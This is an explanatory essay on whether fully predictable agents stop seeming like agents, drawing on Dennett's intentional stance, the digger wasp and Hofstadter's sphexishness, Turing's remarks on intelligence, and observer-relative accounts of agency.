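# Predictability and the perception of agency: why fully predictable agents stop seeming like agents

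## The question, and the terms it needs

People tend to stop seeing something as an agent once they can predict everything it does. In a comment on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a LessWrong post about this effect, one reader describes getting good at the fighting game *Brawl*. He learned how his friends would react to any situation he put them in. If he got behind a friend who was shielding, the friend would roll away, so he waited for the roll and struck. If he threw a friend off the ledge, the friend would jump, so he waited for the jump. Playing them began to feel like playing a "CPU", a character that the computer controls. Meanwhile, he kept losing to the best player in his state, and one day he asked for advice. While they watched a replay, the stronger player told him that he too responded to certain situations the same way every time and played like a robot.

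Nothing in the story suggests that the friends played worse than before, but their observer had learned more about their habits. His own case is more telling, because his friends saw him as a formidable opponent while the stronger player saw him as a robot. The same habits led to both judgments, so the judgment can't depend on the habits alone. There may still be a fact about whether he was an agent, and one of the observers may have been wrong about it. The LessWrong post goes further and claims that agency itself is relative to the observer.

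Apparent agency is the agency that a given observer sees in a system, whether or not the system has it in any further sense. The observer is whoever makes that judgement, with particular knowledge, memory and computing power. A predictor is an observer, human or machine, that tries to predict what the system will do.

### Agency and its neighbours

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals and to adjust what one does in order to reach them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use nearly the same definition and split it into four conditions, which they take largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It is the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. It has a goal. And it adapts, choosing its outputs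 in the light of its inputs so as to pursue that goal. A thermostat meets all four on an easygoing reading: it has a casing, it switches the heating itself, it has a set temperature, and what it does depends on how warm the room is. (Abel and colleagues go on to argue that each condition depends on choices the observer makes.)

None of these conditions refers to prediction. Anyone who knows the temperature of the room can predict what a working thermostat will do, yet the thermostat still meets all four conditions. So someone who thinks full predictability removes agency has to either add something to the definition or show that one of the four conditions depends on prediction in some non-obvious way.

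Acting towards a goal, unlike running through a routine, requires adjustment. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air, but we all expect it to take a fifth step. The stock example of a rigid routine is the digger wasp's, which, as Keijzer (2013) recounts, led Douglas Hofstadter to coin the word "sphexish". The mouse's fifth step is about as easy to predict as anything the wasp does, so if the mouse still looks like an agent and the wasp doesn't, predictability as such can't explain the difference.

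Discussions of this subject often shift from agency to a related idea. One commenter on the LessWrong post complained that the post itself switches between agency, intelligence and personhood.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025, *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*). A poor player has little intelligence in this sense but may have as much agency as anybody. The *Brawl* story mixes the two up, because the player's habits were losing ones. According to another comment under *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, the expert would hardly have called the player a robot if he had been predictably right, so that the expert could follow his thinking and approve of it. That seems a serious objection to using the story as evidence about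 predictability. A cleaner test would need an opponent who plays well and whose moves are all predictable.

Free will concerns whether a choice is one's own in the way responsibility requires, and most accounts say it takes more than pursuing a goal. According to Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, a creature chooses freely when it models itself, imagines several futures and selects among them. Reflexes do not qualify, and neither would a thermostat. Brembs, a neurobiologist, rejects metaphysical accounts of free will and looks instead to flexible decision-making in brains, including brains much smaller than ours. He argues that this flexibility is adaptive because it makes behavior unpredictable. His view ties free will more closely to unpredictability than the definition above ties agency to it.

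Consciousness is having experiences. Dennett points out that people successfully treat chess computers as having beliefs and desires without settling whether the machines are conscious or whether they are deterministic.

Personhood is the standing of a "who" whose point of view others have to take into account. The Antikythera chapter notes that Roman law classed slaves as *instrumenta*, like tools. Slaves could still form aims and pursue them, so a society can withhold personhood from people who clearly have agency. Even if an observer's growing knowledge does reduce apparent agency, the further conclusion that it reduces anyone's moral claims is very doubtful.

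### Predictable to whom, and in what detail

Calling something predictable means little until we say who can predict it, from what information, how far ahead and in what detail.

Agüera y Arcas illustrates this with the film *Before Sunrise*, in which two travellers part at a railway station in Vienna and agree to meet on the same platform in six months. Consider a physicist who tries to forecast where they will be from the positions of their particles. Living bodies amplify small disturbances, so errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Say that the error grows tenfold every τ seconds. To keep the forecast within a distance *d* of the truth after *t* seconds, the physicist must measure the starting positions to within

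*d* × 10^(−*t*/τ).

Agüera y Arcas supposes that τ is one second. With *d* at one metre, a forecast 35 seconds ahead then needs measurements accurate to 10⁻³⁵ metres. That is finer than the Planck length of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which he gives as the limit on how precisely anything can be located, so a forecast six months ahead is impossible by this method. Yet a friend who has heard about the plan can predict the platform and the hour. Before mobile phones, people made such arrangements all the time, and they often worked.

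The friend and the physicist differ both in what they know and in what they are trying to predict. The friend isn't trying to predict where the travellers' hands will be, or what they will do in the six months between. The claim about the *Brawl* players is modest once specified. A practised opponent who knew their habits well could predict actions such as "roll" or "jump" a moment or so ahead. A fully predictable agent is a much stronger idea, because some observer could predict its every act in any detail and however far ahead. No one in the story is close to being that predictable.

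The level of detail also matters when predicting chance events. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can predict the proportion of heads in a thousand tosses fairly accurately, but cannot predict the next toss. The LessWrong post therefore distinguishes randomness from the uncertainty it discusses, in which the observer cannot make any useful prediction, even a statistical one.

This report also relies on the distinction between predicting acts and predicting outcomes. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. If the friend lived on the other side of the city, every turn might be different, but he would still make the same prediction about where they end up. Yudkowsky also gives an example from chess,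 which he plays too weakly to guess Garry Kasparov's next move. His best guess would be the same if a lesser grandmaster were playing in Kasparov's place. His belief that Kasparov is the better player instead raises the probability he assigns to the whole class of final positions in which Kasparov has won.

A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole, and gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that the cases differ. Given the odds of each bounce, one can work out where the ball ends up without considering where it is "trying" to go, but given odds for Kasparov's individual moves, one could not work out who wins without also knowing that he was trying to win. This reply is right about an observer like Yudkowsky, whose odds for the moves are poor, but it is less convincing as a general claim.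 Someone who had the true odds of every move in every position, for both players, could compute the chance of a win without considering Kasparov's aims. How much knowing the goal helps a prediction depends on what else the predictor knows.

A further comment explains the airport case by comparing it to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature as far ahead as you like, but you can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. In all control systems, the actions vary because the circumstances vary, and the result stays the same because the system adjusts its actions to produce it. If this is correct, the passenger is surprised at each turn because they don't know the streets. A passenger with a map and traffic reports might predict the whole route, and the driver would still be heading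 for the airport just as purposefully.

So an observer who can predict outcomes but not acts has some evidence of agency, at least of the thin sort that a thermostat has. The *Brawl* player was in this position with his stronger opponent, whose moves he couldn't foresee, though he could foresee losing. With his friends, he had learned to predict both their moves and the outcome, which was the one they were trying to avoid.

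### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett's paper gives the standard terms for describing a change in how an observer predicts. He distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", and applies all three to the same chess-playing computer. Suppose the computer's queen is under attack and three people want to know what it will do.

A physicist could take the physical stance, using the actual state of the hardware and the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the circuits until a move comes out. Dennett says this would work in principle but calls it a pointless and herculean labour. In practice, people keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

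A programmer could take the design stance. She ignores what the machine is made of and predicts its response to the last move played by following the program's instructions. She can do this at several levels, treating the smallest working parts as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or as transistors and switches. Her prediction comes true unless a part malfunctions.

A person playing chess against a computer takes the intentional stance. He assumes the computer knows its queen is in danger and has the goal of winning, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to save the queen or get something better in return. He is also assuming that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so he will predict wrongly where the design is flawed. He may still have no better option. Dennett judged in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for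 even their designers to predict from the design stance.

Dennett claims that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer lets us predict what it will do, not that it really has them. The predictions are the same whether we speak of "beliefs" or of an "information store". The choice between stances is pragmatic, and one person can switch among them at will, acting as the computer's opponent, redesigner or repairman.

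A mechanical description predicts what a system will do from its parts, its program or a rule that maps inputs to outputs, without mentioning the system's goals. Physical-stance and design-stance accounts can both be mechanical descriptions. When an opponent begins to feel like a machine, the observer has in effect switched from the intentional stance to a mechanical description.

Dennett describes two reasons for making that move. The first is that the more irrationality we find in a creature, the more cumbersome it becomes to predict it by asking what would be sensible, until we give up the assumption of rationality and predict from the design. The *Brawl* player did roughly this with his friends. The second reason applies even to a system with no flaws. Explaining behavior in terms of belief and desire presupposes intelligence, so a science of intelligence must eventually replace such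 explanations with an account of the design.

These reasons support different conclusions. Finding flaws in an opponent is some reason to think him less capable than he seemed, but learning how a capable system works is not, or at least not obviously. A programmer who commented on the LessWrong post had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food. He knew exactly how it worked and was quite willing to say that it had limited agency. The hard question about predictability concerns cases like his, in which the observer can fully describe the system's mechanism and the system still reaches its goal.

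### Ways of staying unpredictable

If a system loses its apparent agency when someone can predict it, it might keep that agency by staying unpredictable. There are three main proposals for how it could do this. First, it could use randomness to decide some of its acts. Icard's *Why Be Random?* describes a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and wonders whether to let a coin decide. Second, it could learn, so that a description of its old habits no longer fits, as the *Brawl* player might have done after watching the replay. Third, it could model the predictor and act on that model. Dennett's chess computer would do this if it had information about its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The opponent would then have to work out what information the computer had about him before he could guess its move.

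## The digger wasp and Hofstadter's sphexishness

Most people who know the story of the digger wasp got it, directly or indirectly, from a 1963 book about the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Hofstadter and Dennett both quoted his account at length.

When a female wasp of the genus *Sphex* is ready to lay eggs, she digs a burrow and looks for a cricket. Her sting paralyses the cricket without killing it, so it stays fresh. She brings it to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone, apparently to check that all is well. Then she comes out, drags the cricket in, lays her eggs beside it, closes the entrance and flies away for good. The grubs later eat the cricket.

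In Wooldridge's account, an experimenter waits until the wasp is inside her burrow, then moves the cricket a few inches away. The wasp comes out, brings the cricket back to the threshold, and goes in to check the burrow again. When the experimenter moves the cricket a second time, the wasp does the same thing. She never pulls the cricket straight in. Wooldridge reports that this once happened forty times in a row.

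Wooldridge thought computer scientists would find the wasp's behavior familiar because it resembles stored subroutines that certain inputs set off. A cricket on the threshold sets off an inspection, whatever happened a minute ago. Smith's *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* describes how a reader's opinion of the wasp changes as the rounds go by. At first she seems prudent, and then stupidly over-cautious. After a few dozen rounds we stop asking whether she is being sensible and conclude that she is stuck, like a broken record. Smith infers that sphexish behavior only appeared to be done for reasons, and was not done even for poor ones.

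The word "sphexishness" comes from Hofstadter's September 1982 column in *Scientific American*, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* as "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity". In the passage about the *Sphex* wasp, he is shocked that such simple machinery underlies what looked like reflection. He calls this quality sphexishness and its opposite antisphexishness. Both come in degrees, and he proposes that "consciousness is simply the possession of antisphexishness to the highest possible degree".

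The proposal is easier to defend as an account of flexible intelligence than of consciousness. We can't tell from the experiment whether the wasp feels anything on her fortieth trip, and a machine could be very good at noticing its own repetitions without obviously having experiences.

### A system that watches itself

Hofstadter thinks the wasp is stuck because she doesn't notice she is repeating herself, so his remedy is for a system to watch its own behavior for repetition. *Sphexishness and Capability* (von Bülow, 2004) quotes his essay's descriptions of antisphexishness as "a general sensitivity to patterns" and an "ability to break out of loops of all sorts".

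The wasp's behavior looks easy to fix. Von Bülow describes her as an automaton with a few internal states. Placing the cricket on the threshold puts her into a state that makes her inspect the burrow. When she comes back from the inspection, she is in a state that makes her pull the cricket in if it is there. If it isn't, she enters a state that makes her search for it, and bringing it back returns her to the inspecting state. She lacks a state for "cricket on the threshold, burrow already inspected". A counter would supply one, for example by making her skip the fourth inspection after three in a row and drag the cricket in.

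But suppose that a cricket dragged in this way sometimes jams in the tunnel, and the wasp has to haul it out and start again. She may inspect three times, jam the cricket, haul it out, and keep repeating this sequence without ever noticing. The counter works correctly on every round, but it has become part of a longer loop. A second mechanism would have to monitor the counter, and a third would have to monitor the second in case it got stuck too. Any finite number of monitors leaves the last one unmonitored.

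One way to stop the regress is to have the system watch itself, using the same pattern-detector on the world and on its own workings. A passage from Hofstadter's earlier book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, quoted in a course handout called *Lecture 6 Quotes*, describes a program of this sort. Unlike an ordinary chess program, it has some idea of where its decisions come from. It has only an intuitive sense of its own processes because it can't monitor them in complete detail. This is expected, since a full record of every step would add further steps to record. Self-watching therefore reduces the levels of watchers needed but leaves some patterns undetected.

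Hofstadter accepts that there is no complete cure for sphexishness. He calls breaking out of a rut "jootsing", for "jumping out of the system". In *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles quotes his claim that no computer or finite brain can formalize all of this endless process, for which Hofstadter cites Gödel in support. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with rules a machine could check, leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. One can add a missing truth as a new axiom, but the enlarged system then has a gap of its own. Similarly, each added watcher closes one gap and leaves another. This analogy does not prove that any particular creature will ever run into a loop.

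Rickles similarly argues that an AI program that rewrites its own rules must follow deeper rules to do so, and these also confine it. If Hofstadter is right, the same is true of brains, so "the highest possible degree" of antisphexishness has to mean the highest degree a finite system can reach.

Smith argues that this limit need not worry a finite creature. Dennett had once claimed that any behavior controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic, meaning that fixed triggers set it off. Smith replies that a finite mechanism can be very large, and that a human life contains only finitely many possible situations. He calculates a generous upper bound by multiplying the nanoseconds in the longest human life by the cubic angstroms within thirty parsecs of Earth, and then by the number of physical states possible in each cubic angstrom during each nanosecond. The product is enormous but finite.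 The size of mechanism that biology can build could still limit us, but that is a different and harder question. For practical purposes, a creature needs to catch only the loops it is likely to meet, and it can do that without an infinite series of monitors, each checking the one before it.

Hofstadter also tried to have such a system built. *Beyond Copycat* (Marshall and Hofstadter, 1996) proposed a "self-watching" successor to Copycat, a program that made analogies. *Metacat* (Marshall, 1999), Marshall's dissertation under Hofstadter, described the resulting architecture.

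### Dennett and the fear of being a wasp

If every finite system has loops that it can't catch, then people have them too. In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, Dennett uses the wasp to describe many people's fear that we may be sphexish as well, only less obviously, and that a cleverer experimenter could play the same trick on us. Tom Stafford's unfinished essay *Sphexishness* ties this fear to determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. According to Stafford, when people imagine living in a deterministic universe, they imagine themselves as the wasp.

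Smith reconstructs an argument from *Elbow Room* that would justify the fear. To avoid sphexishness, a creature has to respond to what things mean. Physical systems can respond only to form, such as the shape of a mark or the pattern of a nerve signal, and form doesn't determine meaning. Human minds are physical systems, so they can't avoid sphexishness.

Smith suspects that "meaning" and "form" change their sense during the argument. The first premise needs only that the creature respond to evidence, for example by treating smoke as a sign of fire. But smoke is a sign of fire because of physical facts about smoke and fire, and a physical system can detect those. It is obvious that a sentence's form doesn't determine its meaning, but much less clear that the same is true of smoke. This seems to be a good objection to the conclusion as stated, but not to the weaker conclusion that physical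 systems track meaning through cues. Whoever controls the cues can still mislead such systems, as conjurors mislead their audiences.

Dennett's own answer is compatible with determinism. He thinks the wasp alarms us because she is so simple. Once we have seen the few triggers that move her, there seems to be nothing else to see. But a determined system can be complicated enough to check its results, notice that a plan is failing and try something else, and people do these things vastly more than the imagined wasp does. Both sorts of creature could exist in the same deterministic world, so the difference between them is how they respond when something goes wrong, not whether their actions have causes.

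Stafford offers a different reassurance, that we are complex. He points to simple deterministic systems that produce endlessly varied and unpredictable forms, and he planned to use Rule 30, a fixed rule for updating a row of black and white cells, as his example. This answers the worry that we are predictable, but it does little to address the worry the wasp raises. A wasp that circled the burrow on some rounds and groomed herself on others, in an order nobody could foresee, would be less predictable than Wooldridge's wasp, but she would be just as stuck if she still never got the cricket in.

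### What the wasps actually did

Keijzer traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and found that the results were mixed from the start. Stafford mistakenly credits the experiment to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen.

Fabre did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp, and the others he tested in her colony were just as stubborn. He wondered whether they were unable to learn from experience, and tested a second colony some distance away. There the wasps fell for it two or three times, or somewhat more, and then took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. The next day, at yet another place, the trick worked every time. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were normal and the others exceptional. According to Keijzer, he gave no reason for this, though it suited his view that instinct is fixed and that God created each species with its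 behavior.

Later observers repeated the test on several species. Keijzer's history gives these results:

| Observer | Wasps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | No change in some colonies, up to forty rounds; in another, wasps dragged the prey in after a few rounds |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea*, on three days | Dragged the prey in after about four, four and seven rounds |
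| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty rounds before a change |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four rounds |
| Teschner, 1959 | One wasp of another species | Fifteen rounds, then seized the prey before he could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | Several rounds, then straight in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Twelve kept going for all fifteen rounds, ten dragged the prey in, five gave up searching, four trials ended for other reasons |

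Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test, moving the prey in random order to fifteen different spots around the entrance, two to eight centimetres away. Of the 22 wasps that either lasted all fifteen rounds or broke the loop, ten broke it. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. Some wasps therefore repeat the routine for as long as anyone has kept testing them, but an observer who expected this of every wasp would often be wrong.

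The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, which puts them in position to pull. To pass the test, such a wasp must find a new way to turn. Teschner also mentions parasites, which would give a wasp a reason to look again. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

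On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide away from the entrance, so the test happens without an experimenter. Teschner watched one wasp bring her caterpillar up six times and fail each time to grab it quickly enough after turning. On the seventh attempt, she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, held it there with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. Gerard Baerends could keep one species in the loop for twenty rounds, but he also found that it looks after several nests at once. A wasp checks the larva and the remaining caterpillars in a nest in the morning, then adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of the day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that she only reacts to what is in front of her.

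Retellings turned a mixed result into a clean one. Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 popular science book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which he lists among his references. The book describes Fabre's forty rounds and, in the same paragraph, reports that the Peckhams' wasp eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check, and he wrote about *Sphex* in general, although his source had described particular experiments. Most of his readers knew little about insects. Dennett first quoted the passage in 1973 and was still using the wasp as an example of rigidity in 2003. Other philosophers and scientists copied it from there, and retellings such as Philosophy Now's *Wasps on Autopilot* repeat the forty rounds. Keijzer found two authors who acknowledged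 the doubts in a footnote but kept the example.

Part of the explanation, he suggests, is that the story was useful to both dualists and materialists. Dualists could say that insects, unlike us, only seem to have minds, while materialists could say that if the wasp's apparent intelligence is mechanical, ours may be too. Neither side had much reason to check how many wasps behaved as the story described.

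### Predictable success and predictable failure

How real wasps behave doesn't settle the philosophical question, because we can still imagine a wasp that behaves exactly as Wooldridge said. That wasp would be predictable, unable to learn, and insensitive to failure, since nothing about a failed round would affect the next one. Each of these traits can occur without the others, though people who tell the story tend to treat them as a single defect.

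A competent adult's answers to sums like 27 + 15 are predictable, but getting them all right doesn't make her look like a mechanism. Anyone who can add can predict hundreds of her answers, with more confidence than Fabre could have had about a wasp in a new colony. Fabre was predictable too, since he moved the cricket as regularly as the wasp fetched it, and Hofstadter jokes that perhaps the experimenter was the one in a rut. But Fabre did it to find out whether the wasp would change her behavior, and he could stop.

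The example of the adult shows that predictability need not destroy apparent agency, but not that predictable success is enough to create it. A pocket calculator gives the same answers, and few people see it as an agent. We may still see the adult as one only because we already know that she is a person. A perturbation test can show how she differs from the calculator. In this test, we change the circumstances and see whether a system changes its actions so that it still reaches its goal. If we smudge a digit, the adult asks what it was. If we take away her pencil, she does the sum in her head. A calculator with a jammed key gives the answer to the wrong sum.

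Suppose a second person always forgets to carry, and so says that 27 and 15 make 32. We show her with a pile of beans that the answer is 42. She agrees, then forgets to carry again on the next sum. If this continues for forty sums, she starts to resemble the wasp. She is no more predictable than the first person, but we have to predict her differently. We predict the first person by working out the right answer, because that is what the first person is trying to do. The same method gives the wrong prediction for the second person, so we do better by learning her faulty procedure and ignoring her goal. In Dennett's terms, the intentional stance works for the first person but fails for the second. Guessing at random wouldn't make her seem more like an agent, because we would lose our predictions without gaining any reason to think that she was adding.

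It seems that something can look like an agent even if it can't learn. Suppose the competent adult has amnesia and can't keep any new memory for more than a few minutes. She will learn nothing from today's sums, but she still corrects a slip when she sees one, and she still looks like an agent. The Peckhams' wasp may be a real example. She broke out of the loop on all three days, but she took about as many rounds to do it on the second day as on the first, and more on the third. She seems to have responded to failure without learning from it, although three trials with one wasp are weak evidence.

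This leaves insensitivity to failure as the most likely cause, but that explanation needs to be qualified, because people are often insensitive to failure too. Von Bülow's two concepts of sphexishness help. He calls an organism's disposition to do B in situations of type S suboptimal if some other behavior, B⁺, would generally serve the organism better in those situations and is "technically easy" for it. B⁺ is technically easy if the organism would usually do it after representing its situation differently, in a way that it is capable of. Pulling the cricket in is technically easy for the wasp, because she does it whenever she is in the right internal state. The disposition is remediably suboptimal if, in addition, a learning process could replace B with B⁺, and that process is worthwhile on balance and technically easy for the organism after repeated failure.

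Von Bülow thinks the wasp has no such learning process, and he calls her sphexishness boring. He calls human sphexishness interesting because people could learn from the mistake but in practice don't. His example is Otto, who is in love with Anna and can't bring himself to phone her and tell her. Otto knows how to use a telephone, and he would call at once if he believed that Anna loved him and was waiting to hear from him. His view of his situation keeps him stuck, and von Bülow suggests that such beliefs are often self-reinforcing. Someone with a phobia avoids the encounters that would show her the danger is small, and someone convinced that others dislike him reads each slight as confirmation.

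Von Bülow relies on Wooldridge for his facts, and later observations make the division less clear. Some wasps switch to dragging the prey straight in. If they switch because of the earlier failures, and not by chance, then wasps of their kind can learn from the mistake in at least a minimal way. The wasps that keep repeating the loop might then count as interesting cases. But learning to skip the visit would have to do the wasp more good than harm, and it may not, because the prey may jam in the tunnel.

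Otto still looks like an agent after his fortieth failure to call, even though he fails as predictably as the wasp does. He worries about it, rehearses what to say, and perhaps asks a friend for advice. His failures affect much of what he does, though they haven't yet led him to call. Wooldridge's wasp shows no such effects. So apparent agency seems to disappear when failure makes no visible difference to anything the system does, not merely when the system repeats a mistake.

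As von Bülow observes, even the imaginary wasp notices that the cricket isn't where she left it, and she doesn't go through the motions of dragging something that isn't there. The experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she found it and brought it back each time. She looks mindless only when we judge her by the further goal of getting the cricket inside. If her goal were just to get it to the threshold, we would call her remarkably persistent.

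Keijzer's rival explanation is that the wasp stops looking like an agent because the experimenter has complete control over her. Fabre's trick doesn't separate control from insensitivity to failure, but Teschner's sandy slopes might. In a hypothetical case there, a wasp's caterpillar slides away forty times with nobody touching it, and she inspects the burrow again after every slide. She should look more like an agent than Fabre's wasp did if control is what matters, but about the same if insensitivity to failure is what matters. It isn't obvious how people would judge her, and both factors could easily play a part.

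Human habits are harder to classify. Someone whose office has moved may drive to the old building on Monday because getting into the car in the morning triggers the old route. During that drive she is much like the wasp, since a cue has started a routine and she isn't checking whether it still serves its purpose. But she notices the mistake when she arrives, and by the end of the week she has probably learned the new route. Whether she seems sensitive to failure therefore depends on how long we watch her.

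Repetition is not a fault in itself, either. Von Bülow points out that we generally should not break patterns like breathing in and out or going to bed every night. Habits are also one of the main ways people get what they want, because a routine that works frees attention for other things. But once a routine is well worn, people forget why they began it, and sometimes forget that there was ever an alternative.

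Von Bülow also describes people who do notice a bad habit and resolve to stop. Someone who eats too many sweets promises herself that she will give them up, changes nothing else, eats them again, and makes the same promise. She has watched her own behavior and seen the repetition, as Hofstadter recommends, but her promise has become part of the pattern. Although she seems to be struggling against a habit on any one evening, a friend who has known her for ten years can predict that she will eat the sweets and then promise to stop.

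## The argument that agency depends on the observer

A friend who can predict both the sweets and the promise may conclude only that the woman has a stubborn habit. The LessWrong post under which the *Brawl* player told his story goes much further, because its author thinks that agency itself comes and goes with the observer's ignorance. The reasoning behind this view is roughly as follows:

1. We call something an agent when that helps us predict or explain it better than a mechanical description does.
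2. An observer who can predict its every act mechanically gains nothing by calling it an agent.
3. There is no more to being an agent than being usefully described as one.
4. So, for that observer, the thing is not an agent.

A guest who has never looked inside a thermostat predicts its behavior best by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20°C. An engineer can make the same predictions by knowing that a metal strip inside it bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. If the argument is sound, the thermostat is an agent for the guest but not for the engineer.

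If we call things agents only when doing so helps us, and it never helps someone who can already predict everything from the mechanism, then the engineer will stop calling the thermostat an agent. This conclusion is only about apparent agency, so it leaves open whether the engineer has seen through an illusion or has merely stopped needing to mention something that is still there. The second is possible, just as tins of soup still contain soup when the cashier scanning their barcodes doesn't need to know what is in them.

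The argument also requires the claim that being an agent is nothing more than being usefully described as one. The claim doesn't say who has to find the description useful. If it has to be the observer who is judging, then agency does depend on the observer. But if it can be anyone, the thermostat is an agent because guests find it useful to describe it as one, and nothing the engineer learns can change that. Some writers who seem to support the argument need only this second, weaker version of the claim.

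One clear merit of the argument is that it concerns only mechanical prediction. We predict a competent adult's answers to sums by ascribing a goal to her, so the argument doesn't imply that she stops being an agent for us. It would imply this only for someone who could predict her answers from her neurons.

### Finding out the rules

The idea is much older than the LessWrong post. Alan Turing ended his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" by discussing intelligence as an "emotional concept". *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes this discussion at length. Turing thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" if we can explain and predict what it does, or if there seems to be little plan behind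 it. Two people might therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them had found out the rules of its behavior.

Turing had tried something like this with chess. In his description of the experiment, A and C are rather poor players, and B works a "paper machine", following a chess program's rules by hand. C plays against either A or the paper machine without being told which, and may find it quite difficult to tell. Turing reported that playing against such a machine feels like pitting one's wits against something alive. B saw the same moves but presumably had no such feeling, because he had to work out each one from the rules. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we no longer regard it as thinking and see only "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

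These remarks fit the claims about when observers call something an agent, though Turing was writing about intelligence. They give less support to the conclusion, because he wrote about what we regard as intelligent and are tempted to imagine. Proudfoot reads him as making a claim about intelligence itself, and compares intelligence to color. On one theory of color, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, she reads Turing as saying that a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator who may ask it about almost anything. Even on this reading, intelligence doesn't vary from one observer to the next, just as a tomato is still red when a color-blind person looks at it. Turing's interrogator has to be average, which rules out AI experts and may also rule out the man who has found out the rules.

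The 2015 LessWrong post does draw the stronger conclusion. Its author guesses that agency is, in many cases, a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict. When a program misbehaves, the user may feel that a hostile mind is opposing him and swear at it, while its programmer sees a bug. A nurse told the author that nurses learn to see difficult patients as algorithms that need debugging, to avoid getting upset. The extreme case is Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. The author says that humans are automatons to Omega. In the comments, he denies that there is any absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

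The user and the programmer are an awkward example for this view because the natural conclusion is that the user was wrong. There was no hostile mind, and the programmer knew it. A defender could answer that the user's theory failed the test of usefulness, because supposing that the program hated him didn't help him predict what it would do next. This seems right, but it shows that an observer's ignorance is not enough for agency. Many things baffle us and are no easier to predict when we ascribe goals to them.

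The author and a commenter discussed a harder case, a tornado that follows you however you dodge. The commenter said that something would have to be steering it. The author replied that your own movements might disturb the air in a way that drew the tornado after you. Someone who didn't know this could still usefully predict its path by thinking "It wants to catch me." According to the argument, the tornado would then be an agent for the person running away, and not merely seem like one, but most people would say that the runner had made an understandable mistake.

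### Alice, Bob and the scale between them

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes a kind of agency that does vanish as the observer learns more, though he presents it as one notion among several. In his example, Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't work out what she will do, so he can only narrow his expectations by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls this Vingean agency, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Yudkowsky is in Bob's position when he expects Kasparov to win but can't guess his moves.

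Bob has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so his estimate of her beliefs always matches, in expectation, his estimate of his own. A commenter proposed a possible exception in which Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he doesn't understand what that means and has to keep using Newton's physics to make predictions. Demski answered that Bob can accept the sentence on her authority, so he still shares all her beliefs. Demski was less sure what Bob should do if Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't divide into equations. In that case, Bob seems to need facts about Alice in particular,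 such as her fondness for the letter beta.

At the other end of Demski's spectrum, Alice's behavior is so simple that Bob can predict it completely, and she no longer has Vingean agency. Between the two ends, each knows some things that the other doesn't. Demski notes that much of the mathematics of agency concerns the predictable end. The theorems behind expected utility theory assume that we know all of an agent's choices, including those it will never face. They then show how to represent those choices by probabilities, which serve as the agent's beliefs, and utilities, which serve as its preferences. Demski thinks this approach may miss an important part of agency. The approach could also count against the observer-relative argument, since theorists still ascribe beliefs and preferences to something whose every choice they already know.

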